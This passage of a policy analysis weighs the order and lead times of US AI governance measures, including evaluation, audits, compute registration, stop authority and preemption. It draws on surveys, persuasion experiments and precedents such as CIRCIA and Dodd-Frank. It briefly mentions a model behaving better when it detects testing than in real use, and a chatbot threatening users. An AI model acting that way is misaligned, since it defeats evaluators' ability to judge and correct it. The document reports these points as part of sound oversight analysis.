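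If Congress makes evaluation compulsory before the evaluator is ready, the effect depends on how the law handles missed deadlines. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI can recommend changes but cannot block a release. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer may release its model without penalty, so the requirement is weakest when CAISI has the most work. Khan suggests tying CAISI's budget to the number of evaluations, or giving it a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the release. OpenAI recognized part of this problem in its blueprint, which calls for compulsory evaluation to begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, and for new responsibilities to be added gradually.

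Eight days after OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic published a framework in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The evaluator would then need more rigorous tests. A rough test can support a recommendation, but a company that loses months of revenue over a test result will want to challenge the method, probably in court.

Audits require qualified auditors as well as standards. Khan found no meaningful pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI, which is why the blueprint asks CAISI to certify auditors and help build the profession. The federal government already certifies private assessors for the cloud services it buys, because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. But there are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the audits, perhaps sooner and with more independence from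 the companies. CAISI would then have to hire the same scarce people for both audits and evaluations, however. An audit against the developer's own framework could begin before common standards exist, though any weakness in the framework would also weaken the audit.

### Which compute measures work now

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described how governments could use computing power to see who is developing AI, influence who can develop it, and enforce rules. It warned that some of these uses were ready for trial while others still needed basic research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) has since sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness.

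The measures a government could use now are mostly administrative. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Regulators can require reports of training runs above a threshold, inspect data centres, roughly estimate activity from electricity use, and restrict chip exports. Identity checks on cloud customers and a registry of advanced chips need some more work but no new science. Software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays is also nearly ready, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years.

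Compute registration needs little more than a threshold, a form and an office, but the office can't yet verify the figures it receives. Ansari examined the EU, the United States and Britain, and found that none had an independent technical way to check them. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to hide the training. A developer could split a training run between cloud companies so that each part falls below the threshold. It could also train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold.

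Chips that count their own operations would address some of this, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for them to become widespread. If a programme began in early 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Built-in switches that disable chips are at a similarly early stage. These mechanisms matter most for an international treaty, under which neither side would accept the other's word. The time to require them is also limited, because governments can impose such designs only while a few manufacturers dominate the market for advanced chips.

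### Stop authority and preemption

Stop authority needs different measures in place depending on when officials would use it. To shut down a system that is already doing damage, they need incident reports, a tested means of shutdown and someone on call to give the order. They don't need laboratory tests to establish that AI agents are breaking into a company's servers. To block a model before release, when it has harmed nobody, they need an evaluation good enough to justify the refusal. An emergency power could therefore work years before a licensing power, although campaigners often talk about the two as one measure.

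Congress can enact preemption quickly, but it needs a working federal regime in place first. Khan's main warning about OpenAI's blueprint is that Congress could override state laws immediately, then wait years for the evaluations and audits that are supposed to replace them. Congress could avoid part of this gap by copying SB 53's definitions and penalties into federal law, but measurements of recursive self-improvement would still be missing because nobody has made them. Preemption is also among the hardest provisions to revisit once it is law.

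The blueprint says that preemption of state law should come with the federal framework "in place". That could mean enacted or working, and the two may be several years apart. A statute could settle the question by keeping each state duty in force until a federal office is enforcing its replacement, though companies would then have a strong interest in having the office declared ready.

| Measure | What has to exist first | Lead time | Templates |
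|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | List of required contents; an office that can hold unredacted copies | About 3 months in California | SB 53, EU code of practice, companies' own documents |
| Whistleblower protection | Definition of a protected disclosure; a recipient; a place to bring claims | About 3 months in California | SB 53, Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank |
| Incident reporting | Definition of an incident; receiving office; confidentiality rules; usage figures | About 3 months in California; years if the definition stays in dispute | SB 53; California's collision reports for self-driving cars |
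| Compute registration | Threshold; filing office; eventually a way to check the figures | Reporting possible now; 5.5 to 8 years for chips that count operations | Biden's 2023 order, EU AI Act |
| Evaluation | Test methods; experts; access to models; clearances and secure computing | Years, with no firm figure | Voluntary testing by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Audit | Standard to audit against; qualified auditors; someone to certify them | Years, with no firm figure | Federal certification of cloud assessors, as a partial model |
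| Stop authority in an emergency | Incident reports; tested means of shutdown; officials on call | Detailed rules due 90 days after enactment in the AI Kill Switch Act | That bill |
| Stop authority before release | Evaluations reliable enough to justify a refusal | Longer than evaluation | Anthropic's proposal, modelled on aviation safety |
| Preemption | A working federal replacement | None for preemption itself; years for a full replacement | State laws that Congress could copy |

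### The case for starting with information

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against waiting for solid evidence of harm before regulating AI, because companies control much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise businesses to be careful about writing down dangers, because the documents may be used against them in court. Governments that wait for solid evidence may therefore wait indefinitely.

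Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about their work. Uncertainty about the risks can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce information and do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary. For example, a compute threshold set at the wrong level may deprive the public of useful products if it triggers a ban, but if it triggers registration, it only makes some companies file an unnecessary form.

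They list 15 process measures, including registration, incident reports, whistleblower protection, third-party risk assessments and documents describing how a developer would shut down a system. In February 2025 they counted nine fully in place in the EU. The United States had one, a government AI institute, and partial versions of two others had only been proposed. California has since enacted several of the measures.

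Companies object that a duty to disclose will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that if stricter rules did follow, it would be because the information had persuaded policymakers, which is how democratic decisions are supposed to work. This is a good answer to the charge that disclosure is unfair, but it doesn't make disclosure easier to pass. A company that expects the information to lead to restrictions has reason to resist a registration requirement almost as hard as the restrictions.

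The distinction is also a poor guide to how soon a measure can take effect. Third-party risk assessment is a process rule, so it is among the measures that Casper and colleagues say governments can pass now, but there are very few assessors. A legislature that assumed a light measure was ready to use could require audits in its first bill and find that nobody could carry them out.

Winter and Bullock base their case for radical optionality on five assumptions, one of which is that institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may run out of time to prepare. Besides disclosure duties and hiring, they recommend channels for sharing information with allies and pre-release testing, some of it compulsory. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost. Bullock concedes that people who are confident that strict rules are worth the lost innovation will find this too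 weak, and that libertarians will worry that a government with the means to regulate will look for reasons to use them.

"Information first" covers both duties to disclose and the capacity to understand what companies disclose. Lead times are a much stronger argument for starting early on the capacity than on the duties. Congress could pass a disclosure requirement in a few months whenever it had the votes, but it could not build a staff of experienced evaluators that quickly.

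### What information achieves without a power to respond

Compute registration is the hardest light measure to justify alone. If officials learn that a company has started a training run ten times larger than any before it, but no law lets them test the model, set conditions or stop the run, it is unclear what they would do about it. They would need the same information to enforce any later limit on training, and an evaluator could use it to plan which models to test. Registration is therefore worth having early, but almost all of its value depends on measures that Congress may never pass.

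The other light measures are more useful on their own, though some more than others. Requiring companies to publish a framework adds little where they already do, though requiring them to follow it adds something. Incident reports help only if a warning incident occurs and somebody notices it in time. Evaluations and whistleblowers can reveal a danger before it does any damage, and the public may then demand stronger rules. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in evaluations than it would in use.

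*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI systems that predict the effects of policies, includes worked examples of how AI laws could fail. In one, a developer reports a serious incident as the law requires but leaves the harmful system running, because the authority that received the report has no power to order a pause. Better forms or a shorter deadline would not fix this. The proposed repair is to pair the reporting duty with a power to pause the system, withdraw permission for it or cut off its computing. In another example, a duty on domestic cloud companies to report large training runs fails because the developer rents computing abroad. A single evaluation before release also fails if users later give the model tools or training that add abilities nobody tested.

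These are exercises in reasoning, not observations of real laws. When Le and colleagues diagnosed eight past governance failures, they picked the same weak point as the official inquiries in only four. The incident example also covers only a direct order. A developer may withdraw the system to protect its reputation, and the government can refuse to buy it without any new authority. Courts could compare the developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, another measure that Casper and colleagues recommend, and a developer that expects this has reason to act on what it reports.

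Incident reporting needs to be backed by consequences. For slow harms, such as repeated bad medical advice, liability or lost contracts may be enough. But a system that is attacking networks can do its damage in hours or days, long before a court hears the case, so reporting the attack is of limited use without an emergency power to stop the system.

### What the order does to the date

This example uses invented figures to illustrate lead times. Congress has a window now and expects another at month 18. A government evaluator takes 24 months to build. Officials can't use the power to block a release until the evaluator is working and they have spent 3 more months trying out their procedures on real results.

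| Passed now | Passed at month 18 | Power to block is usable | If the second window never opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Power to block | Month 27 | An evaluator from month 24, but no power |
| Reporting duty | Evaluator and power to block | Month 45 | Reports only |
| Power to block | Evaluator | Month 45 | A power with no evaluator to guide it |
| Evaluator and power to block | Reporting duty | Month 27 | An evaluator and a usable power, but no reporting duty |

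If Congress funds the evaluator now, the evaluator is ready at month 24 and the power is usable at month 27. Waiting for the second window delays both by 18 months, to months 42 and 45. Passing the power now without funding the evaluator saves no time, although it would look like the boldest choice.

More generally, leaving a prerequisite until the next window delays the measures that depend on it by the time the prerequisite takes to build or the wait for the window, whichever is shorter. In this case the delay is 18 months. Postponing a reporting form that takes one month to design would delay the measures that depend on it by only one month, so it would do much less harm.

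Passing the evaluator and the power together makes the power usable at month 27, the same date as passing the evaluator first and adding the power at month 18. The larger bill therefore helps only if the second window stays shut, and it is more likely to be defeated. Suppose the evaluator alone has a 60% chance of passing now, and the two together have 30%. The larger bill then gives a 30% chance of a usable power at month 27. Starting with the evaluator gives 60% multiplied by the chance that Congress adds the power at month 18, which is more than 30% if that chance is above one half.

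The example leaves out some advantages of easy measures. A reporting duty passed now could produce reports from about month 3, while one passed at month 18 could not produce any until about month 21. Those 18 months of reports might persuade Congress to act again, whereas an unfinished evaluator would have few findings to show. Slow measures are also easier to abandon, since an evaluator that loses its funding at month 12 may never test a model. On Leicht's timetable, a bill passed in the spring of 2027 would produce an evaluator in the spring of 2029, so the evaluator would need money from Congress in the meantime and would begin work under a new president. Its tests could also be out of date by then, which is a reason to fund expert staff and let them choose the tests.

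These drawbacks don't outweigh 18 months of delay for someone who thinks the government will eventually need to block a dangerous release. With room for only one measure and a good chance of a second window, that person should use the first vote for the evaluator. Easy measures belong in the same bill if they don't reduce its support, which is plausible for whistleblower protection and less certain for incident reporting. Someone who expects only one window may do better to use it for incident reporting, a tested means of shutdown and an emergency power to order a shutdown. Those could all work within months without waiting for the evaluator, which can do little more than warn if nobody has the power to act on its findings.

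## Surveys and experiments on support for first and later steps

Several researchers have asked experts which AI measures would work best. Many more experiments, nearly all on climate policy or small personal favours, bear on whether people who accept a mild measure become more or less willing to accept a strong one.

### What experts rate most highly

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports an August 2024 survey of 76 experts, out of 303 invited. The experts rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Each then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

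The table lists six of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommended as priorities. Each range shows the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the risks.

| Measure in the survey | Experts agreeing that it would reduce the risk | Closest governance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Incident reporting |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Evaluation by the developer |
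| Independent testing of the model before release | 62–87% | Evaluation by a third party |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Whistleblower protection |
| Outside check on how the company tests its models | 63–83% | Audit, in part |
| Risk thresholds, set by an outside body, that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Stop authority, in part |

Almost two-thirds of the experts included independent testing, which the survey called an audit, among their ten measures. Registration of large training runs was one of the 27 measures but not one of the eight priorities.

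These opinions predate the incidents of 2026 and concern models such as GPT-4o. They also come from a lopsided group. People working in industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered, and AI safety specialists were the largest group, at 38%. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

This ranking would not show which measures to adopt first even if the sample were perfect. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Those assumptions remove the difficulties that should decide the order. For example, 98% of the experts considered independent testing technically feasible, but two years later Khan found that none of the four dangers in OpenAI's blueprint had an agreed method of evaluation. Uuk and colleagues also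 left out cost, and they warn that someone who thinks a measure would reduce a risk may still oppose adopting it.

A ranking by effectiveness also does not show which measures have enough votes to pass, which take longest to build and which depend on others. The experts' choices suggest that a measure's value may depend on which others are adopted with it. A ban on high-stakes uses did better when the experts chose combinations of ten measures than when they rated it alone, while access for outside researchers did worse. But Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that these shifts may only reflect inconsistent answers to a long questionnaire.

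*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) uses a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements among experts. The paper was published in December 2025, but the answers date from April to June 2024. Of the 203 Europeans invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds, and only three of them came from industry.

In the first round, participants ranked five aspects of AI governance from 1 (most important) to 5. Transparency and fairness came first with an average rank of 2.81, and citizen participation came last with 3.14. Regulation of computing power tied with evaluations and limits on model development at 3.0. Random ranking would have given each an average of about 3, so the order means almost nothing. Participants complained that many of the options were equally important, and Ojanen and colleagues dropped ranking questions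 from the second round.

The ratings in that round were more informative. Eighteen people judged what would keep the EU's AI Act useful as the technology changed. Two-thirds rated enforcement resources "very important", compared with a third for a definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies and 11% for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. This supports funding an enforcer early, though the group was very small and included five policymakers whose institutions might receive the money.

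In the Delphi study, 86% of participants also wanted strong global governance of AI by 2030, but only 28% thought it likely. About half wanted governments to severely restrict larger models for safety reasons within a few years, but few expected it. A legislator who chose measures by how much experts want them could spend the whole political window on measures that the same experts don't expect to be adopted.

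### A list based on argument

Marsh directly addresses the order of measures in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He asks what the US government should do within two or three years, given that nobody knows how AGI will arrive. The piece is a guest post for AI Futures, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and most of the group's staff tentatively agree with it.

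He ranks four possible courses, from most to least preferred: an international agreement to slow development, a US government effort to build a lead and use it for safety research, a race led by a company that is somewhat concerned about safety, and a race led by one that isn't. He favours early steps that make the first two courses more likely and help whichever one comes about. Many popular proposals don't meet this standard. Export controls on chips, for example, might push China towards an agreement or make the United States less interested in one.

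The first of the two remaining recommendations is for Congress to create a joint select committee on AGI, perhaps for two years, with its own staff, the power to subpoena company leaders and access to classified material. Marsh wants the committee because very few members of Congress understand what the companies are trying to build, and the existing committees are large and overburdened.

The second is a chip policy. The government would build a registry of the location and owner of every powerful AI chip, and pay for the development of equipment that limits a data centre to running approved models, so that it cannot train new ones. Marsh expects companies to fight any agreement that requires them to unplug their chips, because they would lose most of their revenue, and to object less if they can keep serving customers. The equipment would need trials in small data centres and eventually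 a few thousand trained installers and auditors. He wants to start soon because each year there are more chips to trace and China depends less on foreign suppliers.

Neither recommendation is among the favourites in the 2024 survey, and incident reporting, which did best there, is not among the measures Marsh is confident about. The results differ mainly because Marsh is preparing for an agreement with China, whereas the survey was about reducing risk from the companies' models under a national or European law. He wants the chip registry so that each side can check that the other is keeping the agreement. Someone who thinks such an agreement is impossible has much less reason to put the registry first.

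Much of the list would take up little of Congress's time, which is an advantage when the window is short. Marsh thinks the executive branch could probably compile the domestic registry under the Defense Production Act, and several existing hiring powers would let it recruit technical staff. Creating the select committee would require a vote but would put no duty on any company. His argument still rests on the untested assumption that legislators who understand AI better will want to do more about it. He acknowledges that more expertise in government could lead to bad regulation or help the executive concentrate power, but he considers this a minor drawback.

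### Whether a small request makes a larger one easier

Advocates of light measures often hope that a legislature that has passed one AI law will find the next one easier to pass. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in individuals, called the foot-in-the-door effect, since the 1960s. In these experiments, the researcher asks some people for a small favour and later asks everyone for a larger one. The effect is present if people who received the small request agree to the larger one more often than those who did not.

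*Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) combined the results of experiments on whether a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one later. The evidence was mixed, and some experiments found that the small request made people less willing. At least one advocate of a ban on superintelligence has cited this as a reason to doubt that weak AI laws lead to strong ones.

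A later meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one, and called the effect small even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agree to the large request, that correlation means about 58% of those who first received the small request agree, compared with 42% of the others. The effect occurred only when the requests served a cause that benefits society, as AI safety arguably does. It didn't depend on the time between requests, which is encouraging for laws passed years apart. But it depended on whether people received an incentive with the first request, and legislators who vote for a first AI law will often have received something in return.

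Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, explains why results vary so much. A small request can set off several psychological processes at once. People may come to see themselves as supporters of the cause or want to be consistent, but they may also resent the pressure and resist. The result depends on which processes prevail. Legislators could react in any of these ways, but they could also decide that Congress has dealt with AI and can move on, which has no real equivalent in an experiment on personal favours.

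Some campaigners prefer the opposite tactic, which psychologists call door-in-the-face, of demanding a great deal, being refused, and then asking for less. An advocate might call for a ban on superintelligence partly to make an emergency shutdown power look moderate. The same meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.15 for this tactic, but only when the second request followed quickly. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), which covered 35 years of research, found that the tactic made people more likely to say they would comply (a correlation of 0.126 across 78 results) but had no statistically significant effect on whether they did (0.052 across 39). Proposing a ban that fails in the spring is therefore unlikely to help a milder bill in the autumn in this way, though it may help in others, such as by drawing attention to the issue.

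### Experiments in which a mild measure reduced support for a strong one

Six experiments published in 2019 address sequencing much more directly, because they varied whether people considered a mild policy before a strong one. The mild policy was a "nudge" that would enrol electricity customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and the strong one was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. To check whether the results were specific to climate policy, the researchers also paired automatic enrolment in a workplace pension with higher social security contributions.

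Some participants decided only on the strong policy, while others could adopt either policy, both or neither. In later experiments everyone decided on both policies, but in different orders. Most participants were recruited online, and one group had graduated from a public policy school.

| Participants | Strong policy | Support when decided alone or first | Support when the mild policy was also available or came first |
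|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online, told more about the costs | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online, told more about the costs | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online, offered the pension nudge instead | Carbon tax | 44% | 44% |
| 409 online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% |
| 401 online | Social security | 59% | 41% |
| 321 policy graduates | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% |
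| 320 policy graduates | Social security | 64% | 54% |
| 379 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% |

Support for the strong policy fell in every comparison except where the mild policy addressed a different problem. Four of the falls were not statistically significant at the 5% level, including the one for social security among the policy graduates. But among the graduates who had worked on public policy, the fall was significant for both topics, so experience did not prevent the effect.

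People who considered the nudge first were less likely to support the tax, but considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. In the experiment with 409 participants, about 85% supported the nudge in either order. This suggests that advocates who plan to propose both a reporting duty and a power to stop models would lose no public support by proposing the power first.

Participants seem to have treated the nudge as a painless solution. They generally rated it at least as effective as the tax, although it would have reduced emissions much less. When the researchers told one group how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and support for the nudge hardly changed. Telling another group that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes raised support for the tax just as much.

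An AI reporting law could have a similar effect, because few voters know how much less it does than a law that lets officials halt a release. Its supporters could help keep the public interested in a second step by saying plainly what the first leaves undone. However, that would also warn companies that more regulation was coming, so the reporting law may lose votes.

The experiments are limited because participants saw the nudge only on a screen and decided on the tax within minutes. Nobody lived under the first policy, benefited from it or learned from it. A duty to report incidents also differs from a nudge because it produces evidence that may support the next measure. Across the environmental experiments, the average reduction in support was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15, almost the same size as the foot-in-the-door effect but in the opposite direction. Neither effect is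 large enough to determine the order in which to adopt AI measures, and a vivid incident or a change of president could easily outweigh both.

### Support among people who have lived with a first step

In *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) studied people already living under earlier climate policies. They surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters in June 2021, around the time of a national vote on a stronger climate law. Each voter saw four pairs of hypothetical policy packages and rated each package from full opposition to full support, for a total of 12,088 ratings. The packages randomly combined emissions targets, taxes on fuel, heating, meat and flights, and uses for the tax revenue.

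Montfort and colleagues then compared these ratings with two signs that earlier policies had benefited the voter: how much the voter reported being influenced by policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour, and the density of charging stations for electric cars in the voter's municipality. Voters who reported more influence were more favourable to higher carbon prices in every sector. Voters in municipalities with a higher density of charging stations were more supportive of carbon prices on transport, where drivers could use the stations to avoid the tax. The link with favourable views of earlier policies was particularly clear among conservatives and people who did not consider climate change an important issue, the groups advocates most need to win over.

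Montfort and colleagues could randomise the packages but not voters' experience of earlier policies, so they describe their main results as correlations. People who already care about the climate are more likely both to say that a subsidy changed their behaviour and to accept a tax. Towns that build charging stations may already have had greener voters. The researchers used statistical controls, which can reduce these problems but not remove them entirely.

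In 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected the stronger law, whose most disputed part was a carbon price on motor fuel. The government returned with a law based on subsidies, and 59.1% approved it in 2023. The two votes suggest that benefits are easier to pass than costs, but they don't show whether sequencing works, which depends on whether voters who have received the subsidies will then accept the carbon price.

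*Public support for more ambitious climate policies* (Goerg, Pondorfer and Stöhr, 2023), a survey of 15,000 Germans, gives less reason for optimism. Support was lower for more ambitious climate policies than for existing ones, especially when the description focused on a higher carbon price. Evidently, people still cared about the cost of the next policy after a first one was in place.

The Swiss results and the nudge experiments are compatible. A mild measure may reduce support for a strong one while people expect the mild one to solve the problem, and raise support once they have benefited from it. The second effect is hard to produce with AI safety laws. Drivers can see a charging station, but most voters would not notice a reporting duty that works well. Companies that build their business on AI might notice if published test results helped them choose safer suppliers, and they could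 become the kind of constituency Dewatripont and Roland describe. A first law intended to build support should therefore produce something that people outside government can use.

### Whether people prefer packages

Experiments on policy packages give conflicting results. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, with 9,115 respondents in the United States and Germany, found that combining measures made a policy seem more effective but also more intrusive. People could focus on the most visibly costly part of a package, but governments could gain support by combining popular measures with unpopular ones. Experiments summarised in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* found that adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised clean energy jobs raised Americans' support for a climate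 proposal by 6 to 14 percentage points.

*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,521 American adults and found that bundling climate policy with other policies either made no difference to support or reduced it. The bundles included social justice and redistribution measures, which liberals favour. The choice of what to add seems to matter more than bundling itself. An AI bill might gain support from a popular measure, such as protection for children who use chatbots, but the same measure could also give opponents another reason to object.

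These experiments measure what voters think of a package, whereas Martinelli and Tommasi's argument for packages is about groups that can block a bill. Preemption might win over the AI companies while making the bill less popular with everyone else. Whether to include it depends on how many senators the companies influence, which a survey of the public cannot measure.

### What surveys can show about votes in Congress

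No published poll or experiment appears to have tested how the order of AI measures affects public support. Researchers have done far more work on climate policy, but the working paper *Increasing public support for climate policy* still lists timing, sequencing and trial runs among the subjects that need more study. Polls that ask about one AI measure at a time can't show the effect of order, because respondents answer as though no other measure had passed.

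A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that Congress had just passed an incident reporting law, then ask everyone whether they support a power to stop dangerous models. They could show half of each group an account of the Hugging Face breach, to see whether an incident makes people less satisfied with reporting alone. With about 400 people in each of the four groups, the experiment would probably detect an effect of 10 points, smaller than several effects in the carbon tax experiments. Asking the same people again six months later would show whether the effect lasted.

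The result would still be a poor predictor of how Congress would vote. Montfort and colleagues point to evidence that people's choices in experiments like theirs closely resemble Swiss voting decisions, but Swiss voters decide on laws directly. In the United States, about 70% of participants in several of the experiments above supported a carbon tax, yet Congress has never enacted one. Supporting a tax in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, and most people who do so will not vote against a senator who opposes it. The industries that would pay the tax are much more likely to act on their opinion.

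National averages are also the wrong figures to use, because the outcome depends on at least four Republican senators, who care about voters in their own states and primaries. Polling those voters on whether they would punish a senator for supporting the bill, or for blocking it, could help predict the senators' votes, but it would not measure the influence of party leaders, committee chairs and donors.

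Public opinion is a better guide to which arguments legislators can use than to how they will vote. If voters believe that a reporting law has dealt with the danger, a senator who wants to avoid a harder vote can safely say that Congress has already acted. If voters know that nobody can act on the reports, that excuse is weaker, though the senator may still vote no.

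## What other fields did with their windows

In other fields, governments have adopted difficult measures in stages, sometimes in a crisis and sometimes over decades. Unlike surveys, this history can show whether the second stage came and how long it took.

| Field | First step | Next step | Did the first lead to the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident reporting | Proposals in March 2020, a reporting law in March 2022 | Rules that put the law into effect, still under review in November 2026 | Not yet |
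| Finance | Bank rescue in October 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, loosened in May 2018 | Partly, with help from lasting public anger |
| Climate | Subsidies, standards and information campaigns | National carbon price, on average 5 to 18 years later | The order is regular, but the cause is uncertain |
| Former communist economies | First market reforms between 1990 and 1992 | Further reform over the following decade | Without a reversal in 13 of 25 countries |

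### Cyber incident reporting

The closest precedent for an AI incident reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which was unusually well prepared. In 2018 Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which included four sitting members of Congress, to develop a national strategy against cyberattacks. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a national incident reporting law. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had entered government agencies and companies through an update to SolarWinds software.

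Congress still took another 15 months to pass CIRCIA, which became law in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* also mentions the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline and the fear of cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Having a proposal ready was not enough to pass the law after the first shock, but it gave legislators something to pass after the third.

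CIRCIA requires companies in critical industries to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents to cover. Companies don't have to report until CISA's rule takes effect. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), Congress gave the agency until March 2024 to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it.

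CISA published its proposal in April 2024, only weeks late, but then missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and its own targets of May and September 2026. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that a lapse in the department's funding postponed public meetings on the rule from the spring to June 2026, when more than 1,200 people took part. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the law passed and six years after SolarWinds.

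The main reason for the delay seems to be how many organisations the rule would cover. CISA put the number at about 316,000, as Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports. Companies complained about the scope, the cost and the overlap with other duties. The complaint about overlap was fair, since 72,000 of those organisations are defence contractors that already report incidents to the Defense Department, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reports that CISA also lost about a third of its workforce after January 2025 and is now trying to rehire. The cuts can't explain the two years CISA took to write the first proposal, but Congress had allowed the agency that much time.

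A reporting law for AI could avoid much of this. SB 53's duties began within months, largely because the statute itself defines a reportable incident and covers only a few developers. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a 90-day deadline for detailed rules, which looks short even with so few companies to regulate, because the Department of Homeland Security has spent more than four years on CIRCIA. Congress could put a workable definition in the law and let the department replace it later. Companies would then have an imperfect duty instead of none if the department missed its deadline.

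We can't yet tell from CIRCIA whether reports build support for stronger measures, because nobody has had to file one under it. Meanwhile, CISA has improved its voluntary reporting form without needing a new law. Since November, the form has used standard terms for attack methods so that analysts can link incidents that look unrelated.

### The bank rescue and the Dodd-Frank Act

In the financial crisis of 2008, Congress gave the banks money first and regulated them afterwards. Within a week of the investment bank Lehman Brothers failing on 15 September, the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with no court review. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and share prices plunged. On 3 October Congress passed an even longer one, which created the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Members had added a special inspector general,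 an oversight panel and limits on executive pay, and required the money to be released in instalments.

The Dodd-Frank Act followed in July 2010. It tightened the supervision of large banks, let the government take over and wind up a failing financial company, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Martinelli and Tommasi's model implies that Congress had bargained badly, since the banks already had the money and could now fight the rules. They did fight, but with unemployment above 9% and voters still angry, the bill got 60 votes in the Senate, three from Republicans.

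A minor provision of an emergency law can give someone the standing to argue for the next one. The rescue law helped the second law in this way, though its drafters probably did not intend it to. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, had proposed a consumer finance agency in a 2007 article. Late in 2008 she became chair of the oversight panel that the rescue law had created, which gave her an official platform to criticise the banks while Congress was writing Dodd-Frank.

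Keeping the new rules proved harder. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, explained why in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Banks are few, organised and always paying attention, while the investors and taxpayers who benefit from regulation are many and scattered. Only a crash holds the attention of those investors and taxpayers long enough for a law to pass. As markets recover, that attention fades, the banks regain their influence and oversight relaxes until the next crash, a pattern Coffee called a "regulatory sine curve".

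The years after Dodd-Frank fit his description well. The law left several hundred rules for agencies to write, and banks could contest each one after most voters had stopped following the subject. In December 2014 Congress used a spending bill to repeal most of a provision that would have made banks move some of their riskier derivatives trading into separate companies. In May 2018 it raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted for the change. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also weak supervision and the looser rules.

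Much of Dodd-Frank survived for more than a decade, including the power to wind up failing firms. The consumer bureau it created also survived in law, although the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff in 2025. This is a reason to pass strong AI measures while attention is high, because even a weakened version may be stronger than anything Congress would pass later. It also suggests that a measure that relies on energetic officials, such as evaluation, is easier to weaken quietly than one that Congress must vote openly to repeal.

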